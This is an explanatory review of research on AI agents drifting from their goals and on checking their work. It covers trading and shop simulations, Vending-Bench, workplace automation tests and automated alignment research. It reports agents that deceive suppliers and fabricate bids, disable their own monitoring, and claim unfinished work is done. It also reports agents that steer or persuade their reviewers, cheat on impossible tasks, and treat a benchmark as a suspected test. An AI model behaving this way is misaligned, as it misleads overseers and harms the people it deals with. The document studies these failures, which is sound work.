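The researchers then gave these models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them manage the fund for the next ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Versions that reason before answering drifted less, but the reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often identified the right goal without fully returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered reliably. When the record included a temporary goal lasting 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. Most of the others again drifted by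 inaction, putting new money into the right stocks but keeping the wrong ones.

These results also suggest that asking an agent about its goal may not tell a monitor whether the agent is still pursuing it. In the older experiment, the goal an agent stated at the end of a run broadly matched its trades. Several of the newer models could identify the right goal while their portfolios still served the wrong one, so a monitor relying on their answers would have approved them.

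A model's record of its own past actions can also keep it from adopting a new goal. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal to emissions by editing the original instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models switched. A user who changes an agent's goal partway through a run therefore can't assume that the agent will switch to the new one.

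The effect was weaker in a second simulation, where the agent orders a queue of emergency-room patients. Its instructions are to put insured patients first, but the messages urge it to put the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over from a GPT-4o mini agent under pressure. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, which may explain the difference. The score counts any departure from instructions, good or bad, so an agent that chose to help the sickest patients would count as having drifted.

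Every takeover in the main pressure test continued the same recorded run, so the models might have ranked differently with another run. Even so, the results add a caution to the earlier finding that a harness can gain by passing failed work to a better model. Passing on just the work and the original goal is probably safer than passing on the whole conversation.

### Stating the goal more firmly

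The simplest remedy is to state the goal more forcefully. Arike and colleagues added sentences telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal", that it should spend its whole budget on it, and that it should ignore the competing goal completely. When the agent faced only pressure to drift, this nearly eliminated drift, and the reduction was statistically significant for every model and both goals. Stronger models showed the largest relative reductions. When the agent had first pursued a temporary goal, the same wording was not enough, because the agent had to break with its own earlier behaviour.

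The added sentences repeat the goal and specify what the agent should do when goals conflict, so the improvement may come mainly from clearer instructions. Menon and colleagues found a similar effect when they stated explicitly that the whole budget included money already invested. GPT-5-mini went from recovering imperfectly to recovering consistently, while the other models improved slightly or not at all.

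In these simulations, a program could check whether the agent is keeping to its goal by adding up the money in each group of stocks. Firmer wording doesn't use such a check. A harness could compute the share of money in the wrong stocks every quarter and block further purchases until the agent had sold them, which would also catch drift by inaction.

### Commitments that code enforces

An agent told to open the red door may forget that goal and wander off to explore, or it may remember the goal but apply it to the wrong thing, as it would if it tried to open the blue door. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, calls the first failure commitment drift and the second binding drift, and built a system to separate them.

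The agents played games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players have to work out the rules for themselves. The model can propose goals, theories and experiments, but ordinary code keeps the records and turns accepted goals into a plan of specific actions on specific objects. Before testing a theory, the model must log a prediction, which the code compares with what happens next. The model's own report that it has finished has no effect, because only logged events count.

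Arjmandi then removed the stored plan. To measure drift without it, the code computed the plan that the full system would have followed, kept it hidden from the agent, and compared the agent's moves with it. The agent abandoned the plan in none of the scored steps with the store and in all of them without it. It never applied the right action to the wrong object in either condition.

The change from 0% to 100% mostly confirms that the store worked as intended, since an agent that never sees a plan is unlikely to follow it step by step. The result is also limited to one game with three runs per condition, and one of the runs without the store produced no plan to score. Binding errors were absent partly because code determines which object each action hit. An early bug in that code attributed 96 clicks in a single run to the wrong object, which led the system to report drift that had not happened.

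Following a plan also did not lead to success, as the agents completed no level in any of the 52 runs, with or without the store. A stored commitment can keep an agent on a bad plan as well as a good one. Plan-following and level completion could both be checked mechanically, since code can compare a move with the plan and the game reports a completed level, but only plan-following improved.

The store works as a goal reference because the model can't rewrite it. A monitor that an agent can alter is not a dependable reference. For example, OpenAI has disclosed that agents disabled their own monitoring, according to ABC News (October 2026).

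### A supervisor that steers during the run

It is harder to write code that judges whether a fourth search on the same subject is useful or wasted than code that compares a move with a plan. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to make that judgement while the agent works. They describe drift as a temporary subgoal replacing the main one. In their example, an agent has to identify an actress before it can answer a question. Its first search finds her, but it searches for the same film three more times instead of moving on.

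The supervisor reads the goal and the record so far. First it makes a quick yes-or-no estimate of whether stepping in now could change the outcome. If the estimate is high enough, it reasons at length and writes an intervention. To train it, the researchers restarted runs from intermediate points, tried several interventions at each one, let the agent finish, and compared the final scores with those of runs that had no intervention. The supervisor learned from the differences.

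They tested it on seven question sets with known answers, using a small model that searches Wikipedia. The score, out of 100, measures how closely the agent's answer matches the correct one. For comparison, the same supervising model either wrote a plan at the start or checked the work at the end.

| Role of the second model | Score before training | Score after training | Agent's turns per task, after training |
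|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | not applicable | 6.4 |
| Plans at the start | 43.7 | 45.9 | 8.8 |
| Checks at the end | 41.6 | 44.9 | 6.8 |
| Steers during the run | 44.5 | 49.4 | 6.2 |

Untrained steering added 1.84 points and trained steering 6.66, with about one intervention per task. The trained supervisor also improved three other small models it had not trained with, by 5.9 to 15.8 points. The supervising model was stronger than the original searcher, which may explain some of the gain over the searcher working alone. But it doesn't explain why steering did better than planning or checking, which used the same supervising model and kind of training.

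Steering can also do harm. In a team of five agents with different roles, an untrained supervisor lowered the score by 1.0 point when it intervened at about a quarter of the turns. When it had to intervene at every hand-off, the score fell by 7.1 points and the number of turns rose from 9.2 to 24.1. A trained supervisor raised the score by 3.9 points in the first arrangement and 5.3 points in the second. Frequent supervision therefore helps only if the supervisor can tell when the work is going well.

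In these tasks, a program could check the final answer but not whether the agent was drifting. The supervisor needed known answers during training but not when it was used. Most tasks took about six turns, so the experiment provides little evidence about slow drift over thousands of steps. Shen and colleagues also measured answer quality, not drift, so some interventions may have helped by giving good advice rather than by correcting drift.

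### A shop that lost money

Running a shop takes much longer than answering a question, and success is just as easy to measure. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 trial in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a messaging service. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs, an evaluation company that partnered with Anthropic on the trial, restocked the shelves.

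The shop's balance fell from $1,000 to under $800, according to Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly*. Anthropic says the steepest fall came when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. The trend for cubes began with an employee's light-hearted request for a tungsten one, and Claudius quoted prices without researching the cost. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

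Customers talked Claudius into offering discount codes, and it gave some items away. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when almost all its customers worked at Anthropic. Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced a plan to drop the codes, but within days it was offering them again. It had chosen a suitable fix once someone pointed out the problem, but nothing in the harness made it stick to that fix.

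Claudius had a tool for keeping notes, since the shop's full history would not fit in its context. But an agent's own notes can be wrong, and Claudius's once recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that had never happened. Anthropic suspects that the model was too willing to please customers because it had been trained as a helpful assistant. This fits the trading simulation, where appeals to helpfulness were the most effective kind of pressure.

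### A manager with the same blind spots

Anthropic changed many things at once for the next phase. Its follow-up report from December, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), describes newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5), a customer database, a web browser, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also collect payment before ordering, and it opened shops in New York and London. Weekly losses became rare.

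Anthropic also added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. The manager refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the whole price of a sale. The discount figures therefore improved more than the shop's finances.

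The approval rate alone doesn't show how good a monitor the manager was, because nobody recorded which requests it should have refused. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have started to make money in spite of the manager, and notes that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses. Some mornings, staff found that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

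A manager agent with the same knowledge as the agent it supervises can miss the same problem. An engineer asked to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its manager were both ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The manager then cancelled the deal at once, so it could act on a correction that it had not supplied itself.

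Rajasekaran's evaluator also shared a model with the agent it checked, but it could test the running application directly, while the manager seems to have relied heavily on what Claudius told it. Anthropic eventually curbed the manager's rambling and some of Claudius's discounts with stricter instructions.

### What required procedures achieved

Anthropic says that requiring Claudius to follow set procedures was one of the most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius would answer a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second phase, its instructions told it to check both with its research tools before replying. Customers then faced higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were realistic.

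The procedure moves the check to before the sale, when Claudius can still change the price. Unlike the manager's approval, it also brings in outside information. A program can do part of this by comparing the quoted price with the recorded cost. But Claudius's procedure was an instruction that the software didn't enforce, so it still depended on the model following it.

Anthropic does not separate the effects of procedures from those of better models and tools. Its employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for bargains. When The Wall Street Journal let its reporters try the system, they found new ways to get free goods. The newspaper stopped the trial after three weeks, according to Futurism's *King Claudius*. Anthropic had intended the trial as a stress test, so it is better evidence of how the shop handles determined customers than of how it handles ordinary trade.

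### A simulated year of trading

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates this work. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year, and its score is the money it has at the end. Some suppliers cheat, deliveries fail, and customers ask for refunds. The table shows average final balances from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
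|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |

All five made a good profit over a simulated year, which the first Claudius did not manage in a month of real trading. But a strong strategy could earn about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's balance, according to an Andon Labs estimate cited on Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page.

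Newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, although the gap is smaller than the margin of about $2,100 that Andon Labs gives for Opus 5. In November, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, put the newer Claude Fable 5.2 in 12th place. The model suspected that it was in a test and said it remembered the paper describing the benchmark. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

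Fable 5.2's suspicions were partly correct, since the simulation does include dishonest suppliers and sudden bankruptcies. These suspicions may have made it too cautious, but the ranking can't show that they caused the poor result. If they did, its score would not reliably predict how it would run a real shop.

A high balance can also hide bad conduct. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers. For example, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use in negotiations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 fabricated bids from suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. These agents kept to their goal of making money, but that goal left out honesty, which most owners would take for granted, so the score rewarded dishonesty.

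### Profit arrives late

Profit is a mechanical check, but it doesn't show which decision was wrong. If a shop ends the year with less money than expected, the cause could be a bad supplier in March, a discount in June or stock that nobody wanted in October. An agent that learns only its final balance knows that it should have done better, but not what to change. Research can have the same problem when the evidence that would settle a question takes years to arrive.

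Random variation between runs makes this harder. Suppose final balances typically vary by $2,000 between runs of the same agent, and a developer suspects that a certain habit costs the agent $200 a year. The developer would need about 1,600 simulated years with the habit and another 1,600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Vending-Bench 2 averages a handful of runs per model, and each run uses many millions of tokens.

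In a simulation, the developer can use shorter runs by saving the state of the shop on a given day, trying several decisions from there, and comparing what follows over the next few weeks. Shen and colleagues trained their supervisor this way, though on much shorter tasks. Decisions with slow effects would still need long runs. Some errors can be caught without a comparison. For example, a program with access to the cost of a cube can flag a sale below that cost on the day it happens, without waiting for the annual balance.

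A real business can't be returned to an earlier day and run again. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents think up their own businesses and try to make a profit with real money. One business, Same Day Funeral Programs, has made two sales and lost $503, while another, Tacky & Bright, has made none and lost $95. With so few sales, the agent can't tell from its balance whether it chose a bad idea, set the wrong price or has yet to reach its customers.

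## Research tasks on which experts may disagree

A shop's balance eventually shows whether the agent running it traded well, but many research tasks have no such measure. A program can confirm that an experiment's code runs, but experienced researchers may disagree about whether the experiment was worth running and how far its result supports a conclusion.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, call tasks on which experts may disagree fuzzy, as opposed to crisp tasks like proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on the right answer. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, nearly anyone can tell whether a photo contains a bus, even if they can't explain how. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. An expert checking the work can then err in the same direction every time, and asking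 more experts with the same training may not help.

### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tests models on work its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. The idea comes from its *How close is AI to taking my job?*, in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his own tasks to AI models, which failed all of them.

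For a larger version, Epoch's staff graded the models' work by hand, using the rubric items they would apply to an employee's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with average scores of 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

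Even when a model scores 82%, a person still has a lot to do. If a task has ten rubric items and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 65% per item, that falls to about 1%. The easier items may also account for much of the score. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

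The failures also depend on which tasks Epoch kept. Epoch's staff removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will keep showing failures, so the scores measure performance on the remaining tasks rather than the whole job.

An agent can have the information it needs to catch an error and still miss it. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A program could have flagged the empty answers, and rerunning a few of them with a larger budget would have shown whether the models or the set-up caused the failures. But the agent would have tried this only if it doubted its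 interpretation, and no error message prompted it to.

In the November tests, models tended to rely on their first attempts, reuse existing ideas and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, much as Anthropic's builder agents praised their own mediocre applications. This is a more serious weakness than failing to find a fault without help, because the models had a better version to compare with their own. If a harness used such a model to choose between its own draft and a colleague's, the model would often choose the wrong one.

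When Epoch tests models on its own work, it settles disagreements about quality by its own standard. Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style from many examples and produced a cluttered graph, while an Epoch designer made a simple chart. Another organisation might have wanted the extra detail. The test measures whether a model can work out what one employer wants, which most employees also have to do, but it can't show which side is right when researchers disagree. It can still reveal differences between models with similar benchmark results. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but their scores on Epoch's own work are 17 points apart.

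Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators similarly compare an agent's work on a freelance project with a paid professional's version. The share of projects on which the agent did at least as well rose from 2.5% to 16% in eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In the newer set-up, a second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The models had also improved, and agents had up to 24 hours of computing time per project, so the rise doesn't show how much the reviewer helped.

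### Do agents do better on work that is easier to check?

The models in Epoch's tests generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. This may be because an agent can correct itself more easily when a program can check the result. Figures from OpenAI, which uses agents in its own research, suggest that other causes matter too.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete researchers' tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate from August to mid-October was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code. Monitoring a training run means watching for problems during the long computation that produces a model. Inference and serving code runs the finished model and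 delivers its answers to users.

If ease of checking were the main cause, agents should have done well on the serving code, because a program can compare a model's answers before and after a change and measure how fast they arrive. A warning about a training run may be harder to assess, since an odd measurement can turn out to be harmless. But serving code has to fit into a large existing system, where one mistake can stop everything. A realistic test may also require many expensive machines, so it may be too slow or expensive for an agent to run repeatedly.

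The monitoring figure may also overstate how well the agents monitor. If nothing is wrong in 79% of the cases, an agent that always reports "no problem" will be right 79% of the time without catching any faults. Readers can't tell whether the agents are good monitors unless OpenAI reports their catch rate and false alarm rate separately.

Task length probably matters too. In October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. If the serving tasks were longer than the monitoring tasks, length could explain some of the difference. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March may not be due entirely to improved ability.

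Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the agents as stumbling on core software engineering. But the 25% figure covers only one kind of code and counts only tasks completed without help, so a task that an agent completed after a single hint from a researcher would not count.

The way OpenAI measures success makes its figures less informative about research judgement. In its September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. The success rates covered only tasks with a ground truth outcome and left out those on which the classifier was uncertain. OpenAI updated its method for its November comparison of March and October, so the exclusions may have changed. If they remain, the success rate across all tasks could be very different from the reported one. Suppose the reported rate is 46% and covers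 60 of 100 tasks. About 28 of those 60 succeeded, and the 40 excluded tasks could bring the total to anything between 28 and 68.

In the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene at least once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue. The success rates therefore mostly cover work that a researcher had already defined, often with that researcher correcting the agent.

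### What a 27-hour time horizon means without a check

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks. They define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that public models have reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

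An agent that succeeds half the time is useful if someone can check its answers. With an exact check, four independent attempts have a 94% chance of including a right answer, and the check will identify it. Without one, the user has four plausible reports, about two of them wrong, and no reliable way to tell which. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence of how far a user could rely on the same agent for a 27-hour literature review.

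METR found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, though progress there may be slower. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, but all three concentrate on programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers in those fields automatically and use the results as training rewards, so other fields may not have seen the same acceleration.

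Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, even though it also consists of programming tasks with measurable results. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained for such conditions. An automatic check may do little to speed up progress unless developers also train on similar tasks. This evidence is limited because the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared.

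Measuring longer tasks is also becoming expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars. A benchmark with checkable answers needs this work only once, but on open-ended tasks experts would also have to grade every new model's answers.

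### Reviewers persuaded by a write-up

When no program can check a piece of research, a developer can ask a second agent to review it. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes doing this with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, mostly on large and difficult projects. The agents often left work undone but reported that they had finished. On a small project to reproduce a published result and test some variations, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it.

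A separate copy of the model gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple work when its instructions told it to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions. On harder work, Greenblatt found four recurring problems:

- An agent that starts its own reviewer sometimes gives it instructions that lead to a milder review.
- A write-up can persuade a reviewer that the agent has achieved something it has not. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer had been told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved.
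- A reviewer's rating may have surprisingly little to do with real progress, partly because runs that cheat get less done but look better.
- Reviewers are much more likely to miss cheating if nobody tells them to look for it and what kind to expect.

A harness can keep the agent from giving the reviewer milder instructions by starting the reviewer itself, with a fixed prompt. Persuasive write-ups are harder to guard against. Anthropic's evaluator could judge a game by playing it, without reading the builder's opinion of it. In research, the explanation is part of the product, so a reviewer has to read the argument to judge whether the conclusion follows. The reviewer could still examine the data and write down its own conclusion before reading the agent's.

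Ratings that favour cheating also undermine resampling, which helps when the reviewer is good. Suppose one run in ten cheats and the reviewer always rates a cheating run above an honest one. If the reviewer picks the run it rates highest out of ten independent runs, the user has a 65% chance of receiving one that cheated, compared with 10% for a single run.

A much simpler check sometimes worked. When Greenblatt asked an agent directly whether it had done everything in its instructions, it typically said at once that it had not. The agent had this information available, as did the coding agents that left obstacles out of their reports. But when an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the agent often called it future work or cited a time limit that didn't exist, and the reviewer often accepted these excuses.

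Agents responded much better to even a hint from a human user. The apparent source of a criticism seems to matter, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments with relabelled errors. A harness could therefore present a reviewer's findings as a user message and record how often the agent then finishes the work, as well as how often it agrees.

Greenblatt's account mainly describes personal experience and gives no catch rate or false alarm rate. The projects were also unusually hard to check, and the agents often ran for a long time without supervision, which probably made the problems more common. Some people told Greenblatt that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less but was less competent on loosely specified tasks.

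Greenblatt suggests that the agents behaved this way because they were trained on hard-to-check tasks, where graders rewarded work that looked complete. This explanation would fit the experiment in which a model trained on medical rubrics learned to write answers that scored well but were worse overall. Greenblatt doesn't think the agents were deliberately sabotaging the work.

### Forecasts and newer models

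In April, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. The forecast covers tasks that are as hard for future models as these tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt also thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it.

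The forecast period has not ended, and the evidence so far is mixed. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about completing the task in 29% of samples. An agent cannot honestly pass an impossible task, so these rates would not apply to ordinary work. They do show that the behaviour continued in later models than those Greenblatt had used.

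In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one writer's judgement, based partly on other users' reactions. Mowshowitz also reports that the model leads TasteVal, a benchmark of judgement about experiments, but adds that TasteVal may mostly measure experimental design and that some of the benchmark's answers may have leaked.

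Epoch's tests provide more direct evidence of improvement. Claude Fable's average rose by 17 points between versions 5.1 and 5.2, assuming the tasks and grading stayed the same. People graded the work item by item, so a polished summary was less likely to earn credit for work the model had not done. Version 5.2 still failed every task by the standard for employees, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra.

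### How sound results can support a false conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider what could happen if agents took over a whole research programme. Their example is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps assess whether the next is safe. This produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not pursuing a hidden objective.

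Their argument doesn't require any agent to deceive anyone. It goes as follows:

1. Researchers can't measure safety directly, because they can't put a possibly dangerous system in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. They use proxies instead, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models.
2. Somebody has to judge what the proxies show about the real system and how to combine many results. Both are tasks on which human judgement may be systematically wrong.
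3. Agents that learn from human feedback on these tasks will learn the same mistakes, and human reviewers will tend to approve them.
4. The final assessment can then be confident and wrong, and developers may release a dangerous system because of it.

The assessment can also be wrong when every result in it is right. Suppose that, before any experiments, a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Each experiment gives a reassuring result, which is three times as likely if the system is safe. If the experiments are independent, the risk falls quickly. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that they all share a flawed assumption that makes a reassuring result equally likely either way. With s for that chance and n for the number of experiments, the odds that the system is unsafe are

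s + (1 − s) / 3ⁿ to 1

The table gives the remaining probability that the system is unsafe.

| Reassuring experiments | If all are independent | With a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |

After ten experiments, an assessor who assumes independence would consider the system almost certainly safe, but the real risk is about one in eleven. More experiments of the same kind would hardly reduce it. Likewise, in the earlier calculation about proofs, repeated readings could not remove an error that the model never noticed. The assessor would learn far more from one experiment that did not rely on the shared assumption than from another ten that did.

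Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in agents' work will be harder to find, for five reasons. Training rewards work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those people overlook. Agents also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the experiment is about. Copies of an agent have the same training and may make the same errors. Agents can produce so much research that nobody can trace how the results depend on each other. Finally, some of their arguments may eventually be too difficult for people to follow.

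All five reasons concern how well reviewers catch errors, but the number of errors left in the work also depends on how many the agents make. Suppose human researchers make 20 serious errors in 100 papers and reviewers catch 70% of them, which leaves six. If agents made ten and reviewers caught 40%, six would also remain. The argument therefore doesn't show that agents' research would be less reliable than people's. Someone would have to measure both how many errors each group makes and what share reviewers catch, which is difficult because the errors reviewers miss are hard to count.

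### Do agents share their errors?

The danger from combining results depends heavily on how often agents make the same mistakes. Several earlier cases suggest that copies of one model tend to make the same ones. Anthropic's shopkeeping agent and its manager were both ready to sign the illegal onion contract, and Opus 4.6 repaired fewer spreadsheets when it checked its own edits than when a small specialised model checked them.

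Different models seem to share fewer weaknesses, since the models that Jiang, Zhang and colleagues gave detailed critiques got stuck on different questions. But those questions had right answers. On open-ended research, models from different companies may still share many weaknesses, because developers train them on much of the same text and often reward similar-looking work.

Human experts aren't independent either. They read the same papers, learn the same methods and can hold the same mistaken assumption for decades. A group of agents should therefore be compared with the group of people it would replace, to see whether the agents share more errors. Researchers could test this by giving both groups old research questions whose answers later became clear, then counting how often two members of the same group were wrong about the same question. None of the cases so far includes this comparison.

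Shared errors also have one advantage, though Bowkis and colleagues give it less weight. If every copy of an agent makes the same mistake, researchers who find it once know where to look for it in all the other work. OpenAI's single sign error led to the withdrawal of three manuscripts within a day. This helps only if somebody finds the first example before people rely on the conclusion.

### Checking a judgement after the fact

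In most fields, later work exposes errors that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that 19th-century physicists thought carried light waves. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. The correction was slow, but no irreversible decision had depended on the aether's existence. By contrast, an error in a safety assessment might become apparent only after a dangerous system was in use.

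Many smaller research judgements can still be checked later. An agent that recommends one of ten training methods is in effect predicting that this method will do better than the others. If the harness records the prediction, researchers can compare it with the results some months later. The comparison comes too late to correct the recommendation, but it shows how far to trust the agent's next one. Once enough of the findings a reviewer judged have been confirmed or refuted, researchers can also use these records to calculate the reviewer's catch rate and false alarm rate, which Greenblatt's account could not provide.

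Delayed checks are slow because they need many settled cases. If one reviewer is right 70% of the time and another 60%, researchers would need about 350 settled judgements from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Questions that have already been settled would provide cases faster, but a model may have read the answers in training, so researchers would have to use questions settled after its training data ended.

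Researchers usually learn the outcome only of ideas they pursue. If a reviewer rejects a good idea, nobody runs the experiment that would show the mistake. A research group could test a few rejected ideas chosen at random. It would spend some money on bad ideas, but it could estimate how often its reviewer rejects good ones.

A reviewer with a good record on settled questions might still do badly on disputed ones, which may have stayed open because they are harder to judge. Training has the same difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues discuss training agents on tasks that people can supervise and relying on the skill to carry over to tasks they can't, but nobody could directly check whether it had. They also consider breaking hard judgements into parts that people can check. That could catch errors within each part, but a shared assumption like the one in the table may look reasonable in every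 part and cause trouble only when someone combines the results.

Epoch and METR report improvement on hard-to-score work, which partly answers this pessimism. If agents make fewer errors of every kind, fewer will get past reviewers. But graders can't mark down errors they miss, so rising scores are weaker evidence about hidden errors than about visible ones. Greenblatt suspects that models are improving faster at making their work look good than at the work itself.

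Delayed checks can help distinguish the two, even for part of a safety assessment. An assessment might include a prediction of how often a new system will cheat in a set of contained tests that the agents have not yet run. If the prediction turns out badly wrong, developers have reason to distrust the rest of the assessment before they release anything. They learn less from a correct prediction, because a system could match every such prediction and still behave differently outside the tests.
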